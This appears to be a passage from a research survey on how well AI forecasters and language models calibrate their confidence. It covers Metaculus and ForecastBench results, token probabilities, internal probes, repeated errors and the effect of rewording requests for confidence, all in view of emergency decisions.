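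The forecasting platform Metaculus holds a seasonal contest for people and AI systems called the Metaculus Cup. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and an AI system came third (Alexander, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*). An AI system won the Cup for the first time in September (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, 2026). A few weeks earlier, AI systems had held five of the top ten places. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) cited those standings as a reason for abandoning an earlier view that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. (De Neufville works with a company that makes one of the systems.) But a Cup has only about fifty questions, and luck has a large influence on who wins.

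Metaculus also runs a more careful comparison, FutureEval, in which teams of ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots answer the same questions. To score a yes-or-no question, Metaculus divides the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome by the probability the professionals gave it, then multiplies the natural logarithm of the result by 100. If the bots gave an event a 60% probability, the professionals gave it 75%, and it happened, the bots score 100 × ln(0.60/0.75), or −22. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the average score for each season. The last column converts this average back into a typical difference in probability.

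| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' probability for what happened, relative to the professionals' |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 11% lower |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 9% lower |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 16% lower |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.2% lower |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% lower |

The professionals' lead in summer 2026 was far too small to be statistically significant (p = 0.935). Any difference between the teams is probably small, though this result doesn't prove that they are equally good. As individuals, people still did a little better and took the top four places.

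The Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, supports the same conclusion. It compares AI systems with "superforecasters", people whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues identified by their exceptional records. On its index, which Harford (2026) explains in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, a perfect forecaster would score 100 and one who always says 50% would score 50. Superforecasters score 68.9, the best AI systems 68.8, ordinary people 62.8 and language models without special tuning just over 61. Harford's examples fit an index that subtracts the square root of the Brier score from 1. If that is right, the superforecasters' Brier score is about 0.10 and the untuned models' about 0.15, so even the best forecasters are far from certainty.

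The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024 and the AI systems answered later questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round of human forecasts for the autumn.

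### What the contest systems add to a model

A crew that asks an assistant for its confidence gets one number from one model. The systems that win contests search for news, run several models or the same model several times, and combine the results. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, most winners also recalibrate the combined forecast against past results and keep it between a minimum and a maximum. The contests therefore show how good a probability can be after people with access to past outcomes have done a lot of work on it, not how good the model's first reply is.

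*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in the spring contest, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, compared with −1.25 for the team of ten bots. Metaculus also entered 65 simple bots, most of which ran one web search and averaged five forecasts from a single model. The best of these, with GPT-5.1, came 18th out of 173, a respectable result for something much closer to an ordinary assistant. The gap between such bots and specialised systems may not last. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) estimates that general-purpose models are only about six months behind the specialised systems.

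Some systems also have help from human forecasters. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. In *Not So Fast*, superforecasters at Good Judgment argue that an AI system anchored to market prices will move whenever the market does, even if the market is overreacting. Good Judgment has an interest here because it sells human forecasts, but the objection is reasonable. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) gives it some support. It tested models on bets about which words company executives would use in calls with investors, and found that the models' forecasts were better calibrated when they started from the market's probability. A model judging whether an aircraft with two failures will stay controllable would have no market price to start from.

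### Confidence near 0% and 100%

High-stakes decisions often depend on small probabilities. A crew might accept a procedure that fails one time in a thousand but reject one that fails one time in twenty, so it matters whether "99% sure" means 99% or 95%. Contest scores are little help in checking this, because they average over all forecasts and few forecasts are close to 0% or 100%. If a system made 50 forecasts at 99% and all were right, its true error rate at that level could still be almost 6%.

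The Brier score barely distinguishes a forecast of 1% from one of 0.1% when the event doesn't happen, because the penalties are 0.0001 and 0.000001, both almost zero. The logarithmic score in FutureEval is much more sensitive to extreme mistakes. If the bots gave 1% to an event, the professionals gave it 10%, and it happened, the bots would score −230 on that question. Over the 99 questions of the spring contest, that mistake would lower their average by 2.3 points, which is more than their entire deficit. The close result therefore suggests that the bots made few extreme mistakes that the professionals avoided. But many builders cap their bots' forecasts to prevent such mistakes, and a model's raw reply has no cap.

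On the true-or-false trivia, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated an average confidence of 99.35% in its raw replies but was right 84.9% of the time, so it made about 23 times as many errors as its confidence implied. Some of these errors may be due to faulty questions, since most of the stronger models scored between 83% and 86%. Gemini's stated confidence was much closer to its accuracy on the logic puzzles, where it stated 98% and was right 97% of the time.

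Many models also round their stated confidence, so they can't express small differences near the top of the scale. In the study by Michael and colleagues, 91% of the confidences that non-reasoning models stated for LifeEval were multiples of five, compared with 61% for reasoning models. A model that always rounds to multiples of five can't state a confidence between 95% and 100%.

### How far contest questions resemble emergencies

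In forecasting contests, the best AI systems give useful probabilities for elections and wars, even though none of these has happened before in exactly the same form. This answers the argument that a probability for an unprecedented event can't be trusted because the event has no track record. The systems can evidently combine knowledge of many loosely similar cases into a good estimate for a new one, which is what a crew would want from a model. However, the evidence for this ability comes from hundreds of scored forecasts about public events, and it doesn't settle whether the ability extends to double failures or rare diseases.

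Good average results can mask poor forecasts on particular subjects. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found that pooling subjects in prediction markets can hide large differences in how well prices are calibrated. AI progress may be a subject that both people and AI systems forecast poorly. Alexander reports that in summer 2026 leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a list of open problems in mathematics, within the year. AI has since solved one. A single miss proves little, because one in twenty events given a 5% chance should happen. But Alexander says that top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, which is harder to explain as bad luck. Some experts doubt that there is a real problem.

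Contest questions also favour forecasters who expect little to change. In spring 2026, 67% of FutureEval's yes-or-no questions ended in "no". Metaculus prompts its own bots to give extra weight to the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". This is good advice about most news, but in an emergency the status quo has already broken down. A model that leans toward the usual outcome may then favour the common diagnosis or the standard checklist when it doesn't apply.

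Contests also differ from emergencies in the time and information available. FutureEval's questions come with background information and precise rules for deciding the outcome, and there are usually many relevant news articles. In spring, the bots had an hour and a half for each question. A crew in an emergency may have a few minutes, a partial description of the problem and instruments that contradict each other. Unusual inputs can also break the software around a model. Metaculus mentions a bot maker who lost about $500 in prize money because of a bug that affected only a rare question format.

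Finally, a crew usually wants to know what will happen *if* it follows one checklist rather than the other. Forecasters call this a conditional question. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions about a year before Alexander's article of November 2026 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought that AI systems were still behind the best human forecasters. Conditional forecasts are also harder to check. If the crew follows the first checklist and lands safely, nobody learns whether the second would have worked.

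## Token probabilities and signals inside the model

Question sets and contests test the confidence a model states. The model also computes many numbers it never writes, and one of them might track the chance of error better. If one did so in every kind of case, a crew could rely on it even without a record of similar emergencies.

### Why next-word training can calibrate a model

The model gives every possible next token a score, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. In the first and longest phase of training, the model predicts each token of real text, and the penalty for each is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average penalty. A model with only this training is called a *base model*.

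The penalty favours calibration. Suppose that in many similar contexts the model gives a 70% probability to one of two possible continuations, but that continuation follows only 60% of the time. The average penalty is −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3, or 0.696. Giving 60% instead would lower it to 0.673, the minimum.

In a multiple-choice question the answer is a single letter, so its token probability is the probability of the whole answer. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic base models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on a wide range of questions with lettered options, and calibration improved with size. Calibration worsened when "none of the above" replaced one of the options, which suggests it may also be worse in emergencies, where the right action may not be among the options considered.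 *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that on US medical licensing questions, answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 96% were right 93% of the time. At that level of confidence, the older GPT-3.5 was right 55% of the time.

Open-ended questions are harder to score because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) sampled 50 replies to each question and grouped them by meaning. It took the share of replies in the largest group as the model's confidence and checked whether that group's answer was right. A model is *semantically calibrated* if this confidence matches how often those answers are right.

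The training penalty doesn't refer to meanings, but Nakkiran and colleagues argue that it should still produce semantic calibration. If a model puts 70% on Paris-type answers and they are right 60% of the time, making all of them less likely would lower the penalty. But the model writes one token at a time, so it has to start this adjustment at the first token, before it has settled on an answer. To do that, its internal state must already contain a good estimate of which answers it is likely to give. The theory therefore predicts that base models will be calibrated on questions where they have such an estimate, even if their answers are often wrong. Only one of the argument's three steps has a complete proof. The others rest on proofs of weaker statements and on the assumption that training makes every easy improvement.

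More than 650 experiments on two sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems support the prediction. Nearly all the base models, including models with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered immediately.

The theory is weak on rare cases because it requires the questions to resemble a reasonably large part of the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on questions about common misconceptions, for example. If one context in ten million concerned combined hydraulic and airspeed failures, correcting the model's probability from 70% to 60% in those contexts would lower the average penalty by about two billionths, so training would put almost no pressure on the model to make that correction. The model's probabilities might still be good if its calibration on other failures carried over, but the theory doesn't guarantee that it would.

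### What tuning and reasoning change

Companies train base models further to turn them into assistants, often with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer. Such rewards don't favour calibration. Suppose one answer is right 60% of the time, the only alternative is right 40% of the time, and a right answer earns one point. A model that gives the first answer with probability *p* earns 0.6*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*) points on average, which is highest when *p* is 1. Training therefore raises the first answer's token probability to 100%, although that answer is still right only 60% of the time.

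OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made this effect widely known with two calibration plots. The model's confidence closely matched its accuracy before tuning and matched it clearly less well afterward, although tuning made little difference to accuracy on multiple-choice exams. The pattern has persisted in newer models. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) found that the base version of Llama-3.1-8B was well calibrated on MMLU and that its tuned versions were significantly overconfident.

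Not all tuning does this. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, a version tuned to imitate sample answers, and a version tuned further on people's preferences between answers. The first two were better calibrated than the third. Imitation tuning uses the same objective as the original training, so the objective seems to matter more than whether a model has been tuned.

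Kadavath and colleagues found that a simple correction fixes much of the miscalibration. It divides all the token scores by one constant, the *temperature*, which makes the probabilities less extreme. With two options and a temperature of 2.5, 96% becomes 78%. But testers have to fit the temperature to marked answers, so, like other corrections based on common cases, it may be wrong for double failures.

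When a model reasons before answering, the condition for semantic calibration fails because the model usually can't predict the result of a long calculation in advance. Base models became underconfident by Nakkiran and colleagues' measure when they reasoned through mathematics problems. On school-level problems, their most common answer was almost always right but often only slightly more common than the others.

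A higher token probability can even be a sign that an answer is wrong. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, studied Qwen3, an open model that can answer with or without reasoning. In the 8-billion-parameter version, answers with a higher probability were more likely to be right when reasoning was off, but less likely to be right when it was on. One likely reason is that after reasoning, the model mostly copies its conclusion, so the probability shows how predictable the copying is. A later section describes a similar reversal on very rare diseases.

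### Stated numbers compared with token probabilities

In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that tuned models' stated confidence was usually better calibrated than their answer probabilities. On trivia questions, GPT-4's calibration error was 0.024 for stated confidence and 0.078 for answer probabilities. The second figure came from the share of ten sampled replies that agreed, so strictly the comparison is between stated confidence and output consistency. Stated confidence was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On a measure of selective prediction where 1 is best, GPT-4 scored 0.937 with stated confidence and 0.950 with sampling.

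Later results don't show that either stated confidence or token probabilities are more reliable in general. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state almost maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. In such models, the spread of the token probabilities separates right from wrong answers much better than stated confidence does. In a different test, described below, token probabilities were far worse calibrated than stated confidence. The comparison also depends on how researchers obtain each measure, as the next section explains.

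### Whether the stated number reports anything internal

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence with the token probability of the chosen answer in 30 open models on eight classification tasks. Across individual questions, the average correlation was only 0.135, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This is partly because both numbers are often near the top of the scale, so they can't vary together. Tuned models showed a slightly higher correlation than base models, but the difference could be due to chance. Their stated confidence was worse calibrated, with an ECE of 0.287 against 0.191 for base models.

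Agreement between stated confidence and token probability doesn't show that either is accurate. One task was to pick the humorous edit of a well-known name from several edits. Accuracy was fairly low, yet stated confidence followed token probability unusually closely. Zhang and colleagues suggest that both may have reflected how familiar the name looked.

If the stated number is only weakly linked to token probability, it may reflect something else inside the model. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) looked for such a source, mainly in Gemma 3 27B, a model made by their employer, Google DeepMind. The model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, called *activations*. The researchers showed the model a question and its answer, then a line break, then a request for its confidence.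 Information flows only forward through the text, so the activations at the line break cannot depend on the request.

Researchers copied a model's activations at the line break after the answer from a low-confidence case into a high-confidence one. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer were unchanged, and the opposite swap raised it. Copying between two high-confidence cases had much less effect. When they blocked the position that produces the number from using the question and answer directly, the output changed no more than in a control condition. Blocking its access to the line break changed the output about twice as often. The model therefore seems to form its confidence just after answering, store it and retrieve it when asked. The interventions had only partial effects, so there are probably other routes as well.

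The stored signal contains information beyond the token probabilities. Six measures based on token probability together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues call this "sophisticated self-evaluation", but in their trivia test, stated confidence was slightly worse than token probability at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones (AUROC of 0.71 versus 0.75).

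### Nearly perpendicular directions

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, asked why stated confidence differs from accuracy when the activations contain information about both. They used three families of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each question, they sampled 50 answers and recorded the share that were right. They trained a probe to predict this share from the activations at the end of the question, before the model had answered. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output correlated at 0.80 with the actual share. A second probe predicted the confidence the model would state.

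Each of these probes corresponds to a direction in activation space. The cosine of the angle between the two directions, which would be 1 if they were the same and 0 if they were perpendicular, stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that stated confidence is poor because the model fails to read out information it already has.

The small cosine is weaker evidence for this than it looks. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two random directions are nearly perpendicular, so the result shows only that the two probes have no special alignment. Their outputs could still be correlated, because activations don't vary equally in all directions. When Miao and Ungar instead computed each direction by subtracting the average activations of low cases from those of high ones, the cosine was +0.26.

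That figure applies when the model only rates its confidence. When the prompt also asked for a solution, the cosine fell as low as −0.63, which Miao and Ungar call "reasoning contamination". The name is misleading, because they told the model to state its confidence before the solution and recorded the activations before it had written either. If the effect is real, it comes from the request to solve the problem, not from the reasoning.

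Their steering experiment tested whether the confidence direction affects what the model writes by adding multiples of it to the activations while the model stated its confidence. On competition mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence was 45% without steering, 18% with the strongest downward push and 86% with the strongest upward push. A direction derived from mathematics problems also shifted confidence on trivia. The effect was smaller in some models. On questions about common misconceptions, Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence went only from 53% to 64%.

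Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to choose how strongly to steer the model on each question, so that its stated confidence would match the probe's estimate. The table shows the ECE in percentage points on the mathematics problems.

| Model | Token probability | Stated confidence | Stated confidence after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 | 14.9 | 3.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 73.5 | 35.1 | 3.3 |
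| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.0 | 36.0 | 10.7 |

The improvement is large, but it comes from the probe, and steering only makes the model write the probe's estimate. The probe learned from mathematics problems with known answers and was tested on more problems from the same set. Such estimates can be less reliable on other kinds of question. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly. When the models were trained only on trivia, their predictions still helped to separate right answers from wrong ones in arithmetic and programming, but were poorly calibrated there. A probe for double failures would therefore face the same shortage of past cases as any other check.

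Other researchers have found parts of the network that raise or lower stated confidence. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) identifies a compact circuit that inflates it and reports that intervening on the circuit improves calibration. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), amplifying 20 internal features linked to uncertainty corrected about 94% of the examined cases in which Qwen3-4B had sounded certain when it should have sounded unsure. These cases were already known to be wrong, however, and someone who could identify such cases in an emergency wouldn't need the correction.

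### What a second model can read from the reasoning

A model may have no usable measure of its own uncertainty until it has written out some alternatives. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, tested this on one model, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, with 270 questions. When the model had to answer without reasoning, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56, barely above chance. They then made it reason longer by inserting "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. On factual questions, about 200 tokens of reasoning raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84, though accuracy hardly changed.

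Podolak and Verma gave DeepSeek's finished reasoning to a second model, GPT-4o-mini, which listed the answers DeepSeek had considered and estimated how likely DeepSeek was to choose each. They counted the second model's confidence as low if these probabilities were widely spread. At the longest setting, this measure separated DeepSeek's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.851 for DeepSeek's stated confidence. They conclude that the model has no direct access to its uncertainty and that its stated confidence largely summarises the alternatives in its reasoning.

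The experiment shows that a second model can get about as much information from the text as DeepSeek's own number provides, but it doesn't rule out another source for that number. The two measures had a rank correlation of only 0.57, so they often ordered the questions differently. The instructions also told DeepSeek to reason about its confidence, and a sample of its reasoning contains remarks such as "My confidence is high". The second model could have used these remarks, which may reflect an internal signal. Podolak and Verma didn't examine DeepSeek's activations. Kumaran and colleagues and Miao and Ungar found relevant information in the activations of other models.

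These results fit together if the model contains the information but uses it poorly when it quickly states a number. For a crew, a "95% sure" given without reasoning is therefore probably less reliable than one given after the model compares alternatives. If the assistant displays its reasoning, the crew can also check whether it considered the other checklist.

### Errors that repeat

People who see only text can also check whether a model's answers are consistent, but this check misses mistakes the model repeats. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected such errors by sampling 15 extra replies to each question and keeping the wrong answers that had the same meaning every time. The table shows how well various signals separated these errors from right answers, measured by AUROC, for Llama-3.1-8B on science questions.

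| Signal | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Output consistency | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Probability of "True" when asked whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe trained on trivia | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| The same, combined with a probe on a second model | 0.94 | 0.83 |

Output consistency is the best signal here that a text-only user can obtain, but it can't detect repeated errors, which look exactly like firm knowledge. The probe does better, but with an AUROC of 0.73 it still scores a wrong answer as safer than a right one in about a quarter of comparisons. Tan and colleagues didn't test stated confidence itself. The closest signal in the table, the model's judgement of whether its answer is true, also became much weaker.

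In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between replies, but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more. Reasoning has a similar effect. In Althoubi's experiments with Qwen3, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when reasoning was on, in all ten comparisons. On one set of mathematics problems, the chance of a match rose from 38% to 51% in the smaller model and from 30% to 49% in the larger. Reasoning also made errors less common, but agreement among the model's replies became a poorer guide to which answers were still wrong.

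Combining agreement with other confidence signals didn't help. Althoubi tried seven ways of giving more confident replies a larger vote, on eight models and five question sets. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a simple majority vote.

A second model can help catch repeated errors. The larger Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. In the table, adding the second model's activations raised the AUROC for repeated errors from 0.73 to 0.83. A crew can't read those activations, but it can ask a model from another company the same question. If the answers conflict, at least one is wrong. The crew learns less if they agree, because the 9.6% comes from science and trivia questions, and an unusual emergency is likely to be hard for every model.

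## Experiments that change the wording of the request

The chance that an answer is right doesn't depend on how someone asks for the model's confidence in it. If a model states 95% for a diagnosis when a clinician requests a percentage, but picks "mostly guessing" for the same diagnosis from a list of labels, at least one of those responses is misleading. Researchers can therefore test stated confidence by keeping the question fixed and changing the wording of the request, even when they have no record of similar cases. But passing this test doesn't show that the stated confidence is accurate, because a model could give the same wrong figure under every wording.

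### The scale

Most requests for a model's confidence ask for a number from 0 to 100. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) gave six models about 3,100 questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. The three numbers each model used most often made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on only 79% of those. GPT-5.2 stated 95 most often and was right 85% of the time when it did. When a model says it is 95% sure, it may just be giving its default number.

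Dai and Wang then tried other scales and converted all the replies to a range from 0 to 1. They compared the scales using *meta-d′*, a measure from psychology. It is calculated from the share of right answers that get high confidence and the share of wrong answers that do. Each share corresponds to a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, and meta-d′ is the distance between the two positions. It is zero if the two shares are equal, and about 1.84 if 90% of right answers and 29% of wrong ones get high confidence. The table shows the results for four of the models.

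| Model | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–20 | 0–50 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.68 | 1.75 | 1.92 | 1.80 | 1.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.30 | 1.40 | 1.52 | 1.44 | 1.42 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.41 | 1.55 | 1.73 | 1.60 | 1.65 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1.08 | 1.20 | 1.34 | 1.24 | 1.22 |

The 0–20 scale did best for every model, but the gain is small. If GPT-5.2 still gave high confidence to 90% of its right answers, the scale would reduce the share of wrong answers given high confidence from 29% to 26%. The poor results of the shortest scales may be partly an artefact of how Dai and Wang defined high confidence. They counted confidence as high above 0.9 in one analysis and above 0.95 in another. On the 0–5 scale, only a 5 passes either threshold, so a 4 counts the same as a 0.

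It's less clear why the 0–20 scale works better than the 0–100 scale. On the 0–100 scale, at least 88% of each model's replies were multiples of five, so the models were already choosing mostly among 21 values, the same number as on the 0–20 scale. Perhaps the shorter scale helps by removing familiar numbers such as 95.

The models handled unusual scales poorly. When the scale ran from 60 to 100, their replies still clustered near the top, and GPT-5.2's meta-d′ fell to 1.38. On a scale from 3 to 38, 9% to 21% of replies were clearly outside the permitted range.

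### Numbers, labels and decisions

Ghosh and colleagues changed the format more drastically in a preregistered audit of five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. On trivia and mathematics questions, the models stated their confidence in three formats: as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and as a choice between answering and passing. In the third format, a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two, and a pass scored zero.

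Questions that got high numbers did not reliably get confident labels or few passes, as they would if all three formats drew on one underlying estimate. The rank correlations were +0.13 between number and label, −0.07 between number and decision, and +0.25 between label and decision, all below the 0.60 minimum the audit set for treating the formats as equivalent.

The models often passed when their stated confidence favored answering. At 90% confidence, answering earns an average of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 points, and passing only makes sense below a confidence of two thirds. The models stated a confidence of 90% or more in 13,121 of 15,000 replies, yet they passed in 26.8% of those, or about 3,500.

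The correlations are low partly because stated confidence crowds near the top of the scale, which also lowered the correlations when Zhang and colleagues compared stated confidence with token probability. One of the five models also had no assistant training and used two of the labels almost exclusively. The models' estimates may therefore have been more consistent than the correlations suggest, but their stated confidence didn't reflect this.

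Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found a closer link between stated confidence and decisions in other models. Across several wordings and formats, stated confidence predicted whether a model would later commit to its answer or abstain much better than it predicted whether the answer was right. In Gemma 4, shifting the activations along a direction linked to stated confidence also changed how often the model abstained. If this holds generally, "95% sure" mainly indicates that the model will commit to its answer.

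For the audit's second finding, on calibration, Ghosh and colleagues converted the labels to probabilities and recalibrated them on questions with known answers. They then compared these probabilities with the agreement among ten sampled replies on 842 questions, 28% of which the models answered correctly.

| | Recalibrated labels | Agreement among samples |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.070 |
| Resolution | 0.032 | 0.064 |
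| Brier score | 0.171 | 0.147 |

The labels had the lower ECE but only half the resolution, the part of the Brier score that measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Their ECE was low because the recalibrated confidence stayed close to the base rate. In nine of the ten combinations of model and question set, it never rose above 50%. The model in the first section that always states 60% is a more extreme case of this. The labels' ECE was also low only after recalibration. The raw numbers, mostly 90 or more, were far above the models' accuracy.

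### When the measurement decides the winner

The previous section reported conflicting results on whether stated confidence or token probability is the better guide. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) trace much of the conflict to how researchers take the measurements. They tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on each of four question sets. Each model gave its answer and its confidence in reply to a single prompt. Kim and Kang then kept the answer, the stated confidence and the mark (right or wrong) fixed, and computed the answer's token probability after different texts, including the original prompt and the question alone.

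The average token probability was 73% after the original prompt and 15% after the bare question. A likely reason is that the original prompt asks for a short guess, but a chat model that sees only a question tends to begin a full sentence, so a one-word reply is unlikely even if it's correct. Kim and Kang found that most of the shift came from the instruction and little from the place where the answer began.

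The text before the answer also changed which answers had the higher probability. The AUROC of token probability was 0.57 after the bare question and 0.76 after the original prompt. Stated confidence, which stayed fixed, had an AUROC of 0.70, so it was better than token probability after the bare question but worse after the original prompt. The better signal clearly changed in 8 of the 20 combinations when measured by AUROC, and in 8 when measured by ECE.

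The next table shows how much each measurement choice changed, on average, the gap between the two signals. The gap averaged 0.304 for ECE and 0.145 for AUROC after the bare question.

| Choice | Change in ECE gap | Change in AUROC gap |
|---|---|---|
| Text before the answer | 0.287 | 0.189 |
| Rule for marking an answer right | 0.181 | 0.033 |
| Method of combining token probabilities | 0.054 | 0.070 |
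| Method of estimating ECE | 0.005–0.027 | – |

The last three rows also refer to token probability after the bare question. When token probability was measured after the original prompt, a stricter marking rule changed the ECE gap by only 0.005. The text before the answer also mattered in four models with up to 72 billion parameters, so larger models have the problem too. A company that builds an assistant for pilots should measure token probability under the prompt the assistant actually uses, because a threshold or correction fitted under another prompt may not carry over.

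### Model size or the kind of change?

Stated confidence was much steadier in some tests than in the Qwen audit. The current version of Kale (2025), *Look It Up*, includes experiments from August 2026 with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models answered 100 factual questions under two requests, one to rate their confidence in the answer between 0 and 1, and the other to accompany the answer with a confidence score between 0 and 1. The two sets of numbers correlated at 0.84 to 0.88.

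Although the two requests mean the same thing, the numbers given in response to one explained only about three quarters of the variation in the numbers given in response to the other. Other figures in the paper are inconsistent, which is a reason for caution. Kale reports that web search made GPT-5 overconfident, with an expected calibration error of 0.17 at 90.7% accuracy. But a model with that accuracy can be overconfident by at most 9.3 points on average, so overconfidence alone can't account for an error of 0.17.

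Xia and colleagues ran a broader robustness test on 11 models, most of them with between 7 and 123 billion parameters. They first tried ten ways of asking for the *answer*. When the answer stayed the same, the stated confidence had a standard deviation of only 1.4 points across wordings. In a separate test, they tried seven ways of asking for the *confidence*. These used different scales, replaced "probability" with "certainty" or "confidence", or asked for phrases instead of numbers. The standard deviation was 8.7 points.

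These averages can hide large swings in confidence. Mistral's 123-billion-parameter model gave the same answer to ten versions of a request about titanium, but stated 100% confidence five times and 0% five times. The question gave titanium's atomic weight as 22, which is its atomic number, and the model may have been reacting to that mistake. A description that a crew types during an emergency is likely to contain mistakes too.

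*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) suggests that rewording a request doesn't eliminate overconfidence. Across the five models tested, stated confidence averaged 60 to 78 points above accuracy. When the request was constructed differently, all five models were still overconfident, and the gap changed by less than 10 points in four of them.

| Test | Models | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
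| Kale | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | A few words of the request | Correlation 0.84 to 0.88 |
| Xia and colleagues | Mostly 7 to 123 billion parameters | Request for the answer | Standard deviation 1.4 points |
| Xia and colleagues | From the same study | Request for the confidence | Standard deviation 8.7 points |
| Ghosh and colleagues | 0.5 to 7 billion parameters | Number, label or decision | Correlation −0.07 to +0.25 |

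Both model size and the kind of change seem to matter. Kale tested the most capable models with the smallest change, and Ghosh and colleagues tested the smallest models with the largest change, so comparing those two tests can't separate the causes. In the more informative tests by Xia and colleagues, changing the request for confidence had about six times the effect of changing the request for an answer. Under the same changes, larger models were steadier, while models with up to 32 billion parameters had more trouble, especially when they had to choose a phrase from a lettered list. Kumaran's results also suggest that the lack of a link between numbers and decisions is partly due to a weakness of the small Qwen models.

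Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of statistic. Xia and colleagues' measure depends only on how far the number moves, so a model that always states 95% gets a perfect score. A correlation depends on the order of the numbers, so it can be low when they are crowded near 100, even if they barely move. With a large current model, a crew that changes a few words will probably get a similar number. The crew has less reason to expect a similar answer if it switches from a number to a label.

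### Phrases instead of numbers

In the tests by Xia and colleagues, confidence expressed in phrases agreed least with the other formats. This is partly due to the conversion table, which turns "almost certain" into 95%. No phrase on the list converts to 100%, so a model that gives 100% as a number can't give a matching phrase.

Assistants also express doubt in ordinary sentences, with words such as "possibly" or "I think". *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these hedges match how consistently a model answers, using 16 models, mostly from 2024. Gemini 2.0 Flash rated how decisively a model worded each claim, from 0 to 1, and checked how far 20 further replies supported the claim. The score is 1 minus the average difference between decisiveness and consistency, with every level of consistency weighted equally.

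Without special instructions, the models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. Many answers contained no hedge, and a model that words everything as a certainty scores 0.5. Adding a sentence or two that asked for uncertainty raised the averages to only 0.50 to 0.62, even with the best request for each question set. No single wording was best for all models.

Liu and colleagues then used longer instructions that described an assistant keenly aware of its own uncertainty and gave examples of hedging. On trivia questions, these instructions raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 0.57 to 0.75 and Llama-3.1-70B's from 0.53 to about 0.73. Liu and colleagues consider the appeal to self-awareness crucial, but instructions with only the hedging examples produced most of the gain, raising both models to almost 0.69.

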